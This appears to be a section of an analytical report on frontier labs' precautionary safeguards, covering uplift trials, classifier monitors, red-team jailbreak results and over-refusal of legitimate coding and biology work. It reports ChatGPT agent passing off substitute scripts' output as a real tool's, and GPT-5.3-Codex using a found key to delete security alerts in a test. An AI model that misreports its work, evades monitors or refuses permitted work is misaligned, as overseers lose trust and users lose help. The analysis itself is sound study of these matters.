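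An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the company had a rigorous process for changing it, which required the board to approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete acknowledged this but said the original promise had been more specific. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* later explained that the company had deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

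Anthropic had to rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 safeguards, but one of its tests, on creative biological engineering, had no clear pass mark. Anthropic treated a score similar to Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence of safety. Its conclusion was probably right, since Opus 4 had improved little on the tests of help with novel weapons, but outsiders could not check it against a standard set in advance.

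The other disputed change came on 14 May, when Anthropic made what it called a "minor revision" and stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. The company's definition of these insiders covers any employee who has access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Whether the revision was minor depends on how many employees that includes, which Anthropic did not say. The change also matters for attacks from outside, because a criminal who takes over one of these employees' accounts may gain the same access. The rule that a second person must approve access reduces that danger.

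Both changes weakened the case that the company was holding itself to rules set in advance. Neither reduced the protection that the classifiers gave.

### A laboratory test of the feared uplift

Anthropic's planning trial and its jailbreak trial both measured written plans, whereas *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested what people could do in a laboratory. The trial ran from June to August 2025, too late to inform the launch, but it could still test the concern that prompted the protections.

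The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. Half the participants could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic (including Opus 4), Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

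These conditions fit the CBRN-3 threshold well. Most participants were undergraduates, and about four in five studied science or technology. The baseline, internet use without AI, is also close to Anthropic's, which was the tools available in 2023.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) did. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

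There were signs of a smaller benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that interval is slightly below Anthropic's 2.8× threshold, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's trial measured the quality of a whole plan.

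### What the null result changes

The trial was too small to reliably detect anything but a very large effect on the core tasks. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to succeed, almost three times the actual share. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

A simple calculation shows how far such a result should change someone's mind. Suppose a person thought it equally likely that AI tripled the odds or made no difference. If AI tripled them, the trial would find no significant effect 27% of the time. If it made no difference, the trial would find none about 95% of the time. After the null result, the probability of a tripling is

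0.27 / (0.27 + 0.95) = 22%

If the odds double, the same calculation gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) = 40%. The result is therefore real evidence against a very large uplift but hardly any against a moderate one.

The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because a determined attacker might use the models more skilfully than these novices did. But they also simplified some of the work, so the trial may have overstated what novices can do.

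A precautionary decision also doesn't depend on the danger being likely. Let *q* be the probability that an unprotected model would give dangerous uplift, *H* the expected harm if it did, *s* the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and *c* their cost. Activating them is worthwhile if

*q* × *s* × *H* > *c*

If *q* is 10% and *s* is 50%, the safeguards are worth up to a twentieth of *H*, which is a very large sum for a pandemic. New evidence that halves *q* also halves the benefit, but this reverses the decision only if the cost was more than half the original benefit. The trial therefore doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to act in May 2025, though it does weaken any claim that Opus 4 was known to be dangerous. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, had told TIME that a user might try to make something like COVID, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

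The weakness of the argument is that a large enough *H* can justify almost any safeguard. It is a useful guide only if someone also measures *c* and is realistic about *s*. Anthropic had not publicly measured *c* for Opus 4, and *s* falls if attackers can switch to another company's unprotected model. The safeguards probably had little effect on most users, since Cunningham and colleagues later found that a rebuilt version of the 2025 classifiers refused less than 0.1% of live traffic. The decision is therefore easy to defend for the public as a whole, but harder to judge for biologists, whose refusal rate is unknown.

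The protections were still in place in February 2026. Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors, and it required ASL-3 safeguards for every model at least as capable as Opus 4. It had not repeated the uplift trial for its most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, and said it reserved such trials for weaker models that might qualify for the lighter safeguards. This saves money on tests that a frontier model would probably fail, but it also means the company no longer gives its strongest models the kind of trial that could justify removing their protections.

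## OpenAI: models treated as High capability as a precaution

In July 2025, two months after Anthropic made a similar decision in releasing Claude Opus 4, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with the biological safeguards for a High capability model, although it had not concluded that the product met that threshold. In February 2026 it did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. The cybersecurity safeguards were likely to affect far more people's work, since programmers routinely write login systems, analyse network traffic and fix security flaws.

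### The evidence on ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the agent as High capability anyway because its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High and the agent was slightly better. A company that waits for one clear jump in capability can miss its models crossing a threshold through a series of small improvements.

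The test results were mixed. A helpful-only version scored no higher than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. It beat them at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but still fell short of the median expert's 42%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. It also designed DNA fragments almost perfectly, but when it could not install a protein-design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's.

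Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with the helpful-only version. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried, but found errors that could delay a semi-experienced person by months. As with Opus 4, this mixed evidence could neither confirm the danger nor rule it out.

*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends that other developers adopt the precautionary classification. OpenAI soon extended it to the reasoning model in GPT-5 and has treated later models in that series the same way.

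### Two monitors in sequence

OpenAI sorts biological content into three categories. Weaponisation covers help with no likely legitimate use, such as evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. High-risk dual use covers help with modifying or growing a biological agent, which may also serve vaccine research. Low-risk dual use covers general explanations. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse weaponisation requests and to avoid giving detailed, practical help with dual-use topics.

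Two monitors then check the agent's traffic, including users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers:

1. A fast topic classifier decides whether the content concerns biology. In tests, it detected 96.0% of biological content, and 73.7% of what it flagged really was biology.
2. A slower reasoning model reads whatever the first stage flags and decides which category it belongs to. On a deliberately difficult test set, it detected 83.8% of the content it should have blocked, and 64.7% of its flags were correct.

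The second monitor checks only the exchanges that the first one flags, so together they would catch about 0.96 × 0.838 = 80% of dangerous exchanges. The agent was also trained to answer safely, and did so for 87.9% of difficult prompts from expert attackers. If the training and the monitors failed independently, about 12.1% × 20% = 2.4% of such prompts would produce a harmful answer that the monitors missed. The true figure could be higher, because a prompt that gets past the agent's training may also get past the monitors. It could be lower, because OpenAI's test of the second monitor included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed.

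About a third of the reasoning monitor's flags were wrong on this test. That figure understates how much the monitor hinders scientists, because OpenAI counts a flag on high-risk dual-use content as correct even when it blocks a vaccine researcher who asked for detailed help. OpenAI said it had prioritized detection and would sometimes block safe uses, but the system card gives no refusal rate for ordinary users or for biologists.

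### Testing the biological safeguards

OpenAI gave an early version of the protected agent to 16 experienced testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI fixed these or decided that its policy allowed the content. Although the testers were looking mainly for dangerous answers, they also reported 25 cases of over-refusal.

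The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI had given the institute the monitor's reasoning and the text of the policy, which ordinary attackers would not have. OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours and warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use.

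OpenAI also tested whether the protected agent helped people without biosafety training. Participants took one-hour quizzes on two subjects related to producing dangerous biological agents, using ChatGPT agent for one and search engines and other ordinary resources for the other. Average scores were 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it on the first subject, and 36.9% and 37.8% on the second. The study was large enough to detect a big effect and found none. But no group used an unprotected version, so the result can't show whether the safeguards prevented uplift or whether ChatGPT agent would have helped little in an hour even without them.

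OpenAI tested its account enforcement by sending two days of the testers' traffic through its normal review process. The system flagged every active tester for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is good evidence that the company can identify people who keep asking for dangerous material. The test did not measure how often OpenAI would ban innocent biologists, because it included none. The company said it was building a trusted access programme that would give legitimate researchers detailed dual-use answers while still blocking weaponisation.

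### Why GPT-5.3-Codex became the first High cyber model

In December 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it would plan as though each new model could reach High cyber capability. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. But OpenAI still judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*.

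According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack and working consistently. The company chose a test for each skill and set a "canary threshold" on each. A High model must be able to pass all three, but passing them does not prove that a model is High, because the tests are easier than attacking a well-defended network.

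GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Its clearest improvement was on simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one scenario it set off too many alerts, found a key in a log file, and used it to delete the alerts. OpenAI had not intended this solution and closed the gap. The model then kept trying similar tricks without success.

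The other two tests showed little progress. GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor on capture-the-flag challenges. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can consistently exploit flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, up from its predecessor's 87%. OpenAI had ruled out High for the predecessor because that model was not consistent enough. The company ran each of the 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times, so the gain amounts to about three more successful attempts out of 102.

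Irregular, a security company, tested the model independently. Its *Model Evaluation* describes the model as "materially similar" to the two GPT-5.2 models and reports that it completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular described the High classification as a conservative deployment posture. OpenAI said in the system card only that it could not rule out that the model had reached High, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

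After the launch, a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its framework required and had broken California's AI safety law. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The framework calls for protections against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. In the system card, OpenAI said this wording was ambiguous and was meant to cover only models that can also work autonomously for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust test of that ability, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether the exemption applied.

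### Most of the cyber monitor's flags were wrong

OpenAI reused the two-stage design for cybersecurity and trained GPT-5.3-Codex to give limited, safe answers to the riskier dual-use requests. The cyber monitor was much less accurate than the biological one:

| | Biology (ChatGPT agent) | Cybersecurity (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant content detected by the topic classifier | 96.0% | Over 90% |
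| Risky content detected by the reasoning monitor | 83.8% | 77.8% of users' prompts, 88.8% of answers |
| Reasoning monitor's flags that were correct | 64.7% | 37.1% on users' prompts, 24.1% on answers |

About three in four of the monitor's flags on the model's answers were wrong. The test used deliberately difficult examples, so this does not give the error rate in daily use. Routine programming should be easier to clear than borderline cases, but dangerous requests are probably much rarer in real traffic than in the test, which would lower the share of flags that are correct.

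False positives can also weaken security. OpenAI listed them among its remaining risks because they overload reviewers with harmless cases and can delay the discovery of a real attacker.

The monitor also missed many attacks. Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six that worked on all six test requests. In another 2,151 hours, they found 132 harmful or high-risk examples that the monitor should have blocked. The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours, and it succeeded on 77.8% of requests with up to 200 attempts per request.

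OpenAI decided that these results were no reason to delay the launch. An attacker who tries 200 times gives the company many chances to notice, and OpenAI tracks suspicious activity on each account. That reasoning is plausible, but it means relying much less on blocking individual requests and more on judging accounts, and wrongly flagging an account can affect an innocent user for longer than wrongly blocking a request.

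### Programmers sent to an older model

OpenAI mainly responded to suspicious activity in Codex, its coding tool, by switching to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model. It expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic", according to *Cyber Safety*, its guide for Codex users. The guide acknowledges that the system may flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, but doesn't give a figure for the share of users or requests affected.

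Some users first learned of the fallback by looking through their logs. In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying customer wrote that Codex suddenly became slower and "got very different feeling" on 12 February, a week after launch. The customer found in the log that GPT-5.2 had answered. OpenAI then added notices, starting with a test version of its command-line tool. Without a notice, a programmer may blame their own instructions for a worse result, or wrongly conclude that the new model is no better than the old one.

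Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a developer's guide to the system, collected false positives that users had reported on GitHub. The kinds of work affected included:

- login and cookie-handling code
- network protocols and binary file formats
- security tests for the user's own software
- a machine-learning competition entry
- changes to a program's user interface that involved no security prompts

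OpenAI staff thanked users for such reports and said the reports would help tune the classifier. The reports are good evidence that the errors affected ordinary programming, but they can't show how common the errors were, because people rarely file a report when a tool works normally.

How much a rerouted programmer lost would depend on the task. OpenAI's closest published comparison is with GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.3-Codex performed about as well as that model on a test of ordinary changes to OpenAI's own code, so rerouting may have made little difference on similar work. The gap was larger on simulated attacks. Of the 11 scenarios GPT-5.2 Thinking attempted, it completed 7 and GPT-5.3-Codex completed 10. Security specialists therefore probably lost more each time they were rerouted, and they were also more likely to trigger the monitor.

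After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute all requests from an account to the weaker model, including harmless ones. A programmer whose login code was wrongly flagged a few times could then get that model for everything else. OpenAI said it planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests.

Vaughan advises programmers to state their defensive purpose clearly. That may not work, since *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that models refused users more often when the users claimed to be authorised. Vaughan also suggests switching to GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI does not treat as High capability. Users who switch avoid the safeguard but get a weaker model, and counts of refusals or rerouted requests would not include that loss.

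### Trusted Access and its critics

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) argues that models able to work alone for hours or days could make finding and fixing flaws much faster. Individuals can verify their identity on a website, and companies can apply for whole teams. Approved users may do high-risk work such as testing a client's defences or analysing malware. OpenAI still monitors them and can withdraw their access.

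Users objected to the checks immediately. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one complained that the company was "clawing back" access through false alarms and locking out people who had not verified their identity. Users the classifier had wrongly flagged had to hand over personal information to regain access to a model they had paid for. OpenAI acknowledged in its guide that joining the programme "may not be a good fit for everyone", and said it wanted very few users to need it.

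The complaints continued as OpenAI extended the safeguards. In March 2026 it first applied them to a general-purpose model, in both ChatGPT and the API, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). In July, Vaughan (2026) listed reports that the classifiers for GPT-5.6 had made Codex "operationally unusable" for blue teams, the specialists who defend an organisation's systems. Others reported interruptions during authorised defensive work and routine maintenance. Vaughan concluded that the people who most needed AI for defence were the most likely to be blocked.

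OpenAI responded by expanding access for vetted users. In August it split its programme for these users, now part of the Daybreak product range, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models without the system-level safeguards, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security work. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that identity and use-case checks will not prevent all misuse, but argues that they lower the risk enough to let more defenders use powerful models.

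A vetting programme for specialists is a reasonable answer for a large security firm. It does less for a programmer who has no security job and whose login code triggers a false positive. That programmer needs a more accurate classifier, because the programme may not accept them and vetting is a cumbersome way to correct an error.

### Where the refusals come from

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) contains the company's closest approach to a same-weights comparison. OpenAI sent several models requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together, and counted how many they completed. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported the same main figures:

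| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The first two rows compare one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without its system-level safeguards. Removing them made almost no difference because the model itself refused nearly all of these requests. A test that only switches classifiers off can therefore miss most of the help that specialists lose to safety training. OpenAI had to retrain the model to remove those refusals, so the 95% result comes from a version with different weights.

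The refusals may have been appropriate. OpenAI's published example is a request for a complete program that bypasses a Mac's password protection and decrypts the cookies stored by a web browser. Either a security tester or a thief might need this, and many people would want a public model to refuse.

OpenAI also designed the test to measure refusals, so it doesn't represent security work in general. With Daybreak Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for a browser's JavaScript engine, under the standard step limit. It also did better at finding and reporting flaws, apparently because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter reports. So a model that refuses 98% of one set of requests can still be very good at related tasks.

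The less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, produced useful results for defenders. OpenAI used it to find two previously unknown flaws in the engine of Google's Chrome browser and reported them to Google. A security firm with early access said it finished work in under a day that earlier models had failed to complete after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose that testimonial, so it shows what is possible rather than what a typical customer gained.

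### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, so it no longer relied on precaution there. In biology, it still took the precaution of treating the model as High. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says OpenAI did so because the model passed the expert-based thresholds on three of four tests, and adds that laboratory uplift studies may eventually change this conclusion.

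The biology results also show how often the model refuses. OpenAI reports each score twice, the second time counting every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct, so that safety training can't hide a dangerous ability:

| Biology test | Reported score | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
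| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

On the third test, the gap of 26.7 points corresponds to 16 refused questions out of 60. The model answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, or 86%. If it would have done as well on the 16 it refused, its training lowered its score by about 14 correct answers, or 23 percentage points. That is a substantial loss for a biologist with similar questions, although OpenAI wrote this test around the stages of making a biological weapon.

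Models treated as High capability refuse at very different rates. On earlier runs of this test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or held back on 30% of questions, GPT-5.3-Codex on 8.3% and GPT-5.2-Codex on 0.1%. A biologist could therefore get much more help from one OpenAI model than from another.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI strengthened both the model and the system around it. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For accounts OpenAI considers high-risk, Astra refuses a broader range of security requests, and the monitors review more of the user's history. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests, but it measured this without the system-level safeguards, so the result doesn't show how often users of the finished product are refused.

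With Astra, OpenAI also added monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model itself is doing something unauthorised. These run whenever the model uses tools and require significant computing power. If a monitor flags something in ChatGPT or Codex, the task may pause until the user reviews it. In other companies' software, the task stops. Before the launch, OpenAI warned that its safeguards could wrongly interrupt long-running tasks, as well as work with no obvious connection to security. It expected them to "create more friction than we ultimately intend".

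A mistaken flag can also cut off a whole company that builds products on OpenAI's models. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI can suspend an organisation's access to a High or Critical cyber model over suspicious activity. If the organisation labels each of its users, OpenAI can suspend one person instead, after human review and warnings. Customers can appeal if they need access back within seven days. OpenAI describes the share of traffic affected only as "small".

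### No coding score for the protected product

OpenAI appears not to have published a coding benchmark comparing the same model with its safeguards on and off. The cyber results in its pre-launch announcement of Astra came from the version with Daybreak Blue access, which most users don't have. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported a perfect score on ExploitBench and also reported that the released model blocked exploit creation. A reader could easily assume that the released model earned that score.

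The missing comparison matters most for routine programming, where nobody expects a safeguard to intervene. OpenAI's "a small portion of traffic" could mean one interrupted task in 1,000, which would barely change an average score, or one in 20, which could lower it by several points. The company could measure the effect of its system-level safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol by running the same coding benchmark with ordinary access and with Daybreak Blue, a comparison it has already made for advanced security requests.

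## Google DeepMind: early-warning thresholds for Gemini models

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its Critical Capability Levels to give itself time to prepare protections before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI acted once they could no longer rule out a dangerous capability. An alert should come earlier, while Google is still confident that a model is below the critical level. The cyberattack alert did, but Google lost that confidence about weapons at the same time as the first weapons alert.

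### How far below the critical level

Google DeepMind (2024) planned from the start to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to get notice before a model reached a critical level. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the resulting margin a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level.

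A simple model shows how large the buffer must be. Let *C* be the critical level and *A* the alert threshold, both on one scale of ability. Let *v* be the improvement per month, *T* the months between tests, and *u* the ability that the tests fail to draw out. A model that scores just below *A* may really have an ability of *A* + *u*, and its successors may gain another *v* × *T* before anyone tests again. The assumption is therefore safe only if

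*C* − *A* ≥ *v* × *T* + *u*

If the safeguards take *P* months to build and the company doesn't want to delay a release, the gap has to be at least *v* × (*T* + *P*) + *u*.

Suppose the critical level is 80 points, models gain 4 points a month, tests take place every three months, safeguards take two months to build, and tests underestimate ability by 6 points. The gap between the alert and the critical level must be 4 × 5 + 6 = 26 points, which puts the alert at 54. If progress doubles to 8 points a month, the gap grows to 46 and the alert drops to 34. At that faster rate, monthly testing would shrink the gap to 30 and allow an alert at 50.

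A low alert threshold is safer, but it flags more models that are far from dangerous, and each of these needs further testing and perhaps safeguards. The formula also assumes steady progress. A sudden jump in ability can use up the whole buffer, so Google DeepMind also tests any model that might show an exceptional increase.

### Gemini 2.5 and cyberattacks

Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, was the first model to reach the cyber alert threshold. At the time, a model reached the critical level above it, "Cyber Uplift Level 1", if it helped with high-impact attacks enough to cut their overall cost at least tenfold. Google judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of that level, but still applied protections and began testing more often, which means a smaller *T* in the formula.

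Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that explores several lines of reasoning at once, followed in August. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) gives these results:

| Challenges solved | Easy (college student) | Medium (graduate student) | Hard (experienced professional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into simulated servers | 73 of 76 | 13 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Key skills for real attacks | 6 of 8 | 17 of 28 | 4 of 12 |

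The second set is more relevant to the tenfold cost reduction. Google and outside experts studied real attacks and identified the skills those attacks required: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. A model that automates even part of this work could make an attack cheaper. Google's security specialists reviewed the scores and individual runs, and concluded that Deep Think had met the alert threshold but not the critical level, because it still struggled with the hard challenges.

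Google counted a challenge as solved if any of the model's many attempts succeeded, and it allowed 50 attempts at each hard key-skills challenge. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would pass such a challenge 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% of the time. This scoring rule overstates the model's reliability, but it reduces the hidden ability *u*. It also suits cyberattacks, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked and try again.

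### Deep Think and weapons

Deep Think was also the first Gemini model to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At the time, a model would reach the critical level if it gave a "low-resourced actor" significant help with dual-use scientific protocols, substantially increasing the actor's ability to cause mass casualties compared with someone who used no generative AI.

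Google began with multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry, on which Deep Think beat every earlier Gemini model. Such tests can't confirm a danger on their own, so specialists also graded open-ended answers on biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. The specialists found that these answers were often more detailed than those of earlier models, and sometimes more accurate, but did not consistently get an attacker through all the key bottlenecks. For chemical weapons, Google had no open-ended test of its own and relied on outside testers.

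The decisive evidence came from eight internal and seven external experts, who worked through attack scenarios with the model. They estimated how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save, and reported "substantial uplift in some parts of the harm journey" compared with web searches. Experts can consider practical obstacles that a multiple-choice exam doesn't cover, but their judgement is hard to check because the card gives neither the estimates nor the score that would trigger an alert. Google withheld details of the attack scenarios to prevent misuse.

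Google could not rule out that Deep Think had already reached the critical level, so the alert gave no advance warning in this case. Either the buffer was too small or Deep Think's capabilities had jumped too sharply for any regular testing schedule to provide a warning. Google could still act before release because it had already tested the model.

It launched Deep Think on 1 August 2025 with these protections:

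- measures in the model and the surrounding system to block dangerous answers, combined with limits on how much each person could use the model
- automated monitoring of past conversations, followed by human review of those it flagged
- suspension of accounts after human reviewers confirmed serious misuse
- continued red-teaming, including attempts to find universal jailbreaks

Google's security for the model weights already met the level its framework required. An internal council reviewed a safety case before the launch, though some outside testers had delivered only interim results by then. The model card gives no figures for how many attacks the protections stopped or how many harmless requests they blocked, so readers have to rely on the company's judgment that the safety case was sound.

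### From Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.1

By November 2025 Google had decided that Deep Think had not reached the critical level for weapons after all, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google settled the question in under four months, while Anthropic had still not settled it for Claude Opus 4 nine months after that model's launch.

The same report placed Gemini 3 Pro below even the alert threshold for weapons, although the new model beat Deep Think on some biology benchmarks. Google had changed its framework to measure expected harm instead of ability alone, and called the new version "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The test results gave some support to this judgement. Experts found that, apart from saving time, Gemini 3 Pro offered little beyond what the web provides. An outside evaluator found that it could save time for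 technically trained users but was of little use to people with less training, and sometimes hindered them. Google also considered preliminary results from a randomised laboratory trial of novices. Its description matches that of a 153-person trial that later found no significant benefit on its core tasks. But because Google changed the model and the framework together, outsiders can't tell which change removed the alert.

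Google continued to apply weapons safeguards to Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, though the model had not triggered the alert. A company that keeps safeguards after the reason for them has weakened doesn't have to rebuild them when a stronger model arrives. But its users continue to bear any loss of helpfulness the safeguards cause, so the company has even more reason to measure that loss.

In cybersecurity, progress was much faster. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard key-skills challenges, while Deep Think had solved 4 three and a half months earlier. At that pace, models would solve six more challenges each quarter, so a buffer between quarterly tests would have to cover half of the 12. The comparison is rough because the models may have had different numbers of attempts, but it shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. Google added 13 harder challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro completed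 none of them from start to finish. Google therefore judged that the model was still below the critical level, though it remained above the alert threshold.

Gemini 3.1 Pro reached no critical level in any domain in February 2026:

| Domain | Main finding for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Alert reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Highly accurate and actionable information, but not novel or complete enough at critical stages | No |
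| Cybersecurity | More capable than Gemini 3 Pro | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Raised the odds of changing people's beliefs up to 3.6-fold over a non-AI baseline, the same as Gemini 3 Pro | No |
| AI research | Average of 1.27 on tasks where 1 equals a human reference solution, up from 1.04 | No |
| Misalignment | Near-perfect on three tests of awareness of its own situation, inconsistent on others | No |

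The weapons finding offers limited reassurance. In November, Google called Gemini 3 Pro's information "occasionally actionable", and three months later it described Gemini 3.1 Pro's as actionable without that qualifier. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below the threshold because its information lacked novelty and completeness, which a stronger model could remedy.

### Gemini 4

Google restricted access to the whole of Gemini 4 Argon, releasing it on 30 September 2026 only to vetted cybersecurity experts to keep it from hackers, according to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The experts got the model without guardrails through a trusted access scheme called the Fairwind Program, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Google said the model had already found a critical flaw in software used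 by hospitals around the world.

On 13 October the company opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Defenders therefore had thirteen days to look for flaws before everyone else had the model, which is a short time to repair hospital software. The delay also kept other users from using Argon at all during that period, even for routine programming.

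Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole. AI was automating some components, but people remained involved. For weapons and loss of control, Google assessed Argon against both its critical levels and the newer Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a tracked level marks a risk that is already significant and calls for proportionate protections. An alert, by contrast, warns that a model may reach a critical level before the next tests.

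Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October. The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026) reported that access was limited to trusted defenders and that Google had measured the public cybersecurity scores without guardrails. The Culled Criterion is an AI-assisted news site, so its account deserves some caution. If it is right, Carbon's scores, like those OpenAI published for Astra, were measured on a product most people can't use.

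### What Google publishes about refusals

Google's model cards report how refusals changed from one model to the next. Deep Think scored 9.9 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on following instructions while remaining safe. Google attributed such losses to over-refusal, which it listed as Deep Think's main content-safety limitation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for unjustified refusals differed from Gemini 3 Pro's by only 0.08 points, equivalent to one borderline prompt in 1,250.

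The cards give only the changes, not the underlying rates, with unjustified refusals described only as remaining "low". Google also revises its tests between cards and warns that results from different cards aren't directly comparable, so readers can't add up the changes to get a trend from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.1.

Even an exact figure would not show what the safeguards cost, because two things change at once:

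change between versions = effect of the new safeguards + effect of everything else in the new model

If new classifiers lower the score by 3 points and better training raises it by 3, the card shows no change, which hides the safeguards' effect. Conversely, a loss may not come from safeguards. Deep Think's 9.9-point loss coincided with new weapons safeguards, a different way of reasoning and new kinds of training, any of which might have made it refuse more. The test may also have contained few questions from biologists or security engineers, since Google's content policies mainly concern subjects such as hate speech, sexual material and bad medical advice.

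The coding results have the same limitation. Deep Think solved 87.6% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, compared with 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google took these scores from the Gemini app, so they presumably come from the product with its safeguards on. OpenAI has published less than this for its protected models. The scores show that a model with weapons safeguards can do very well on programming puzzles, but not whether it would have scored higher without the safeguards.

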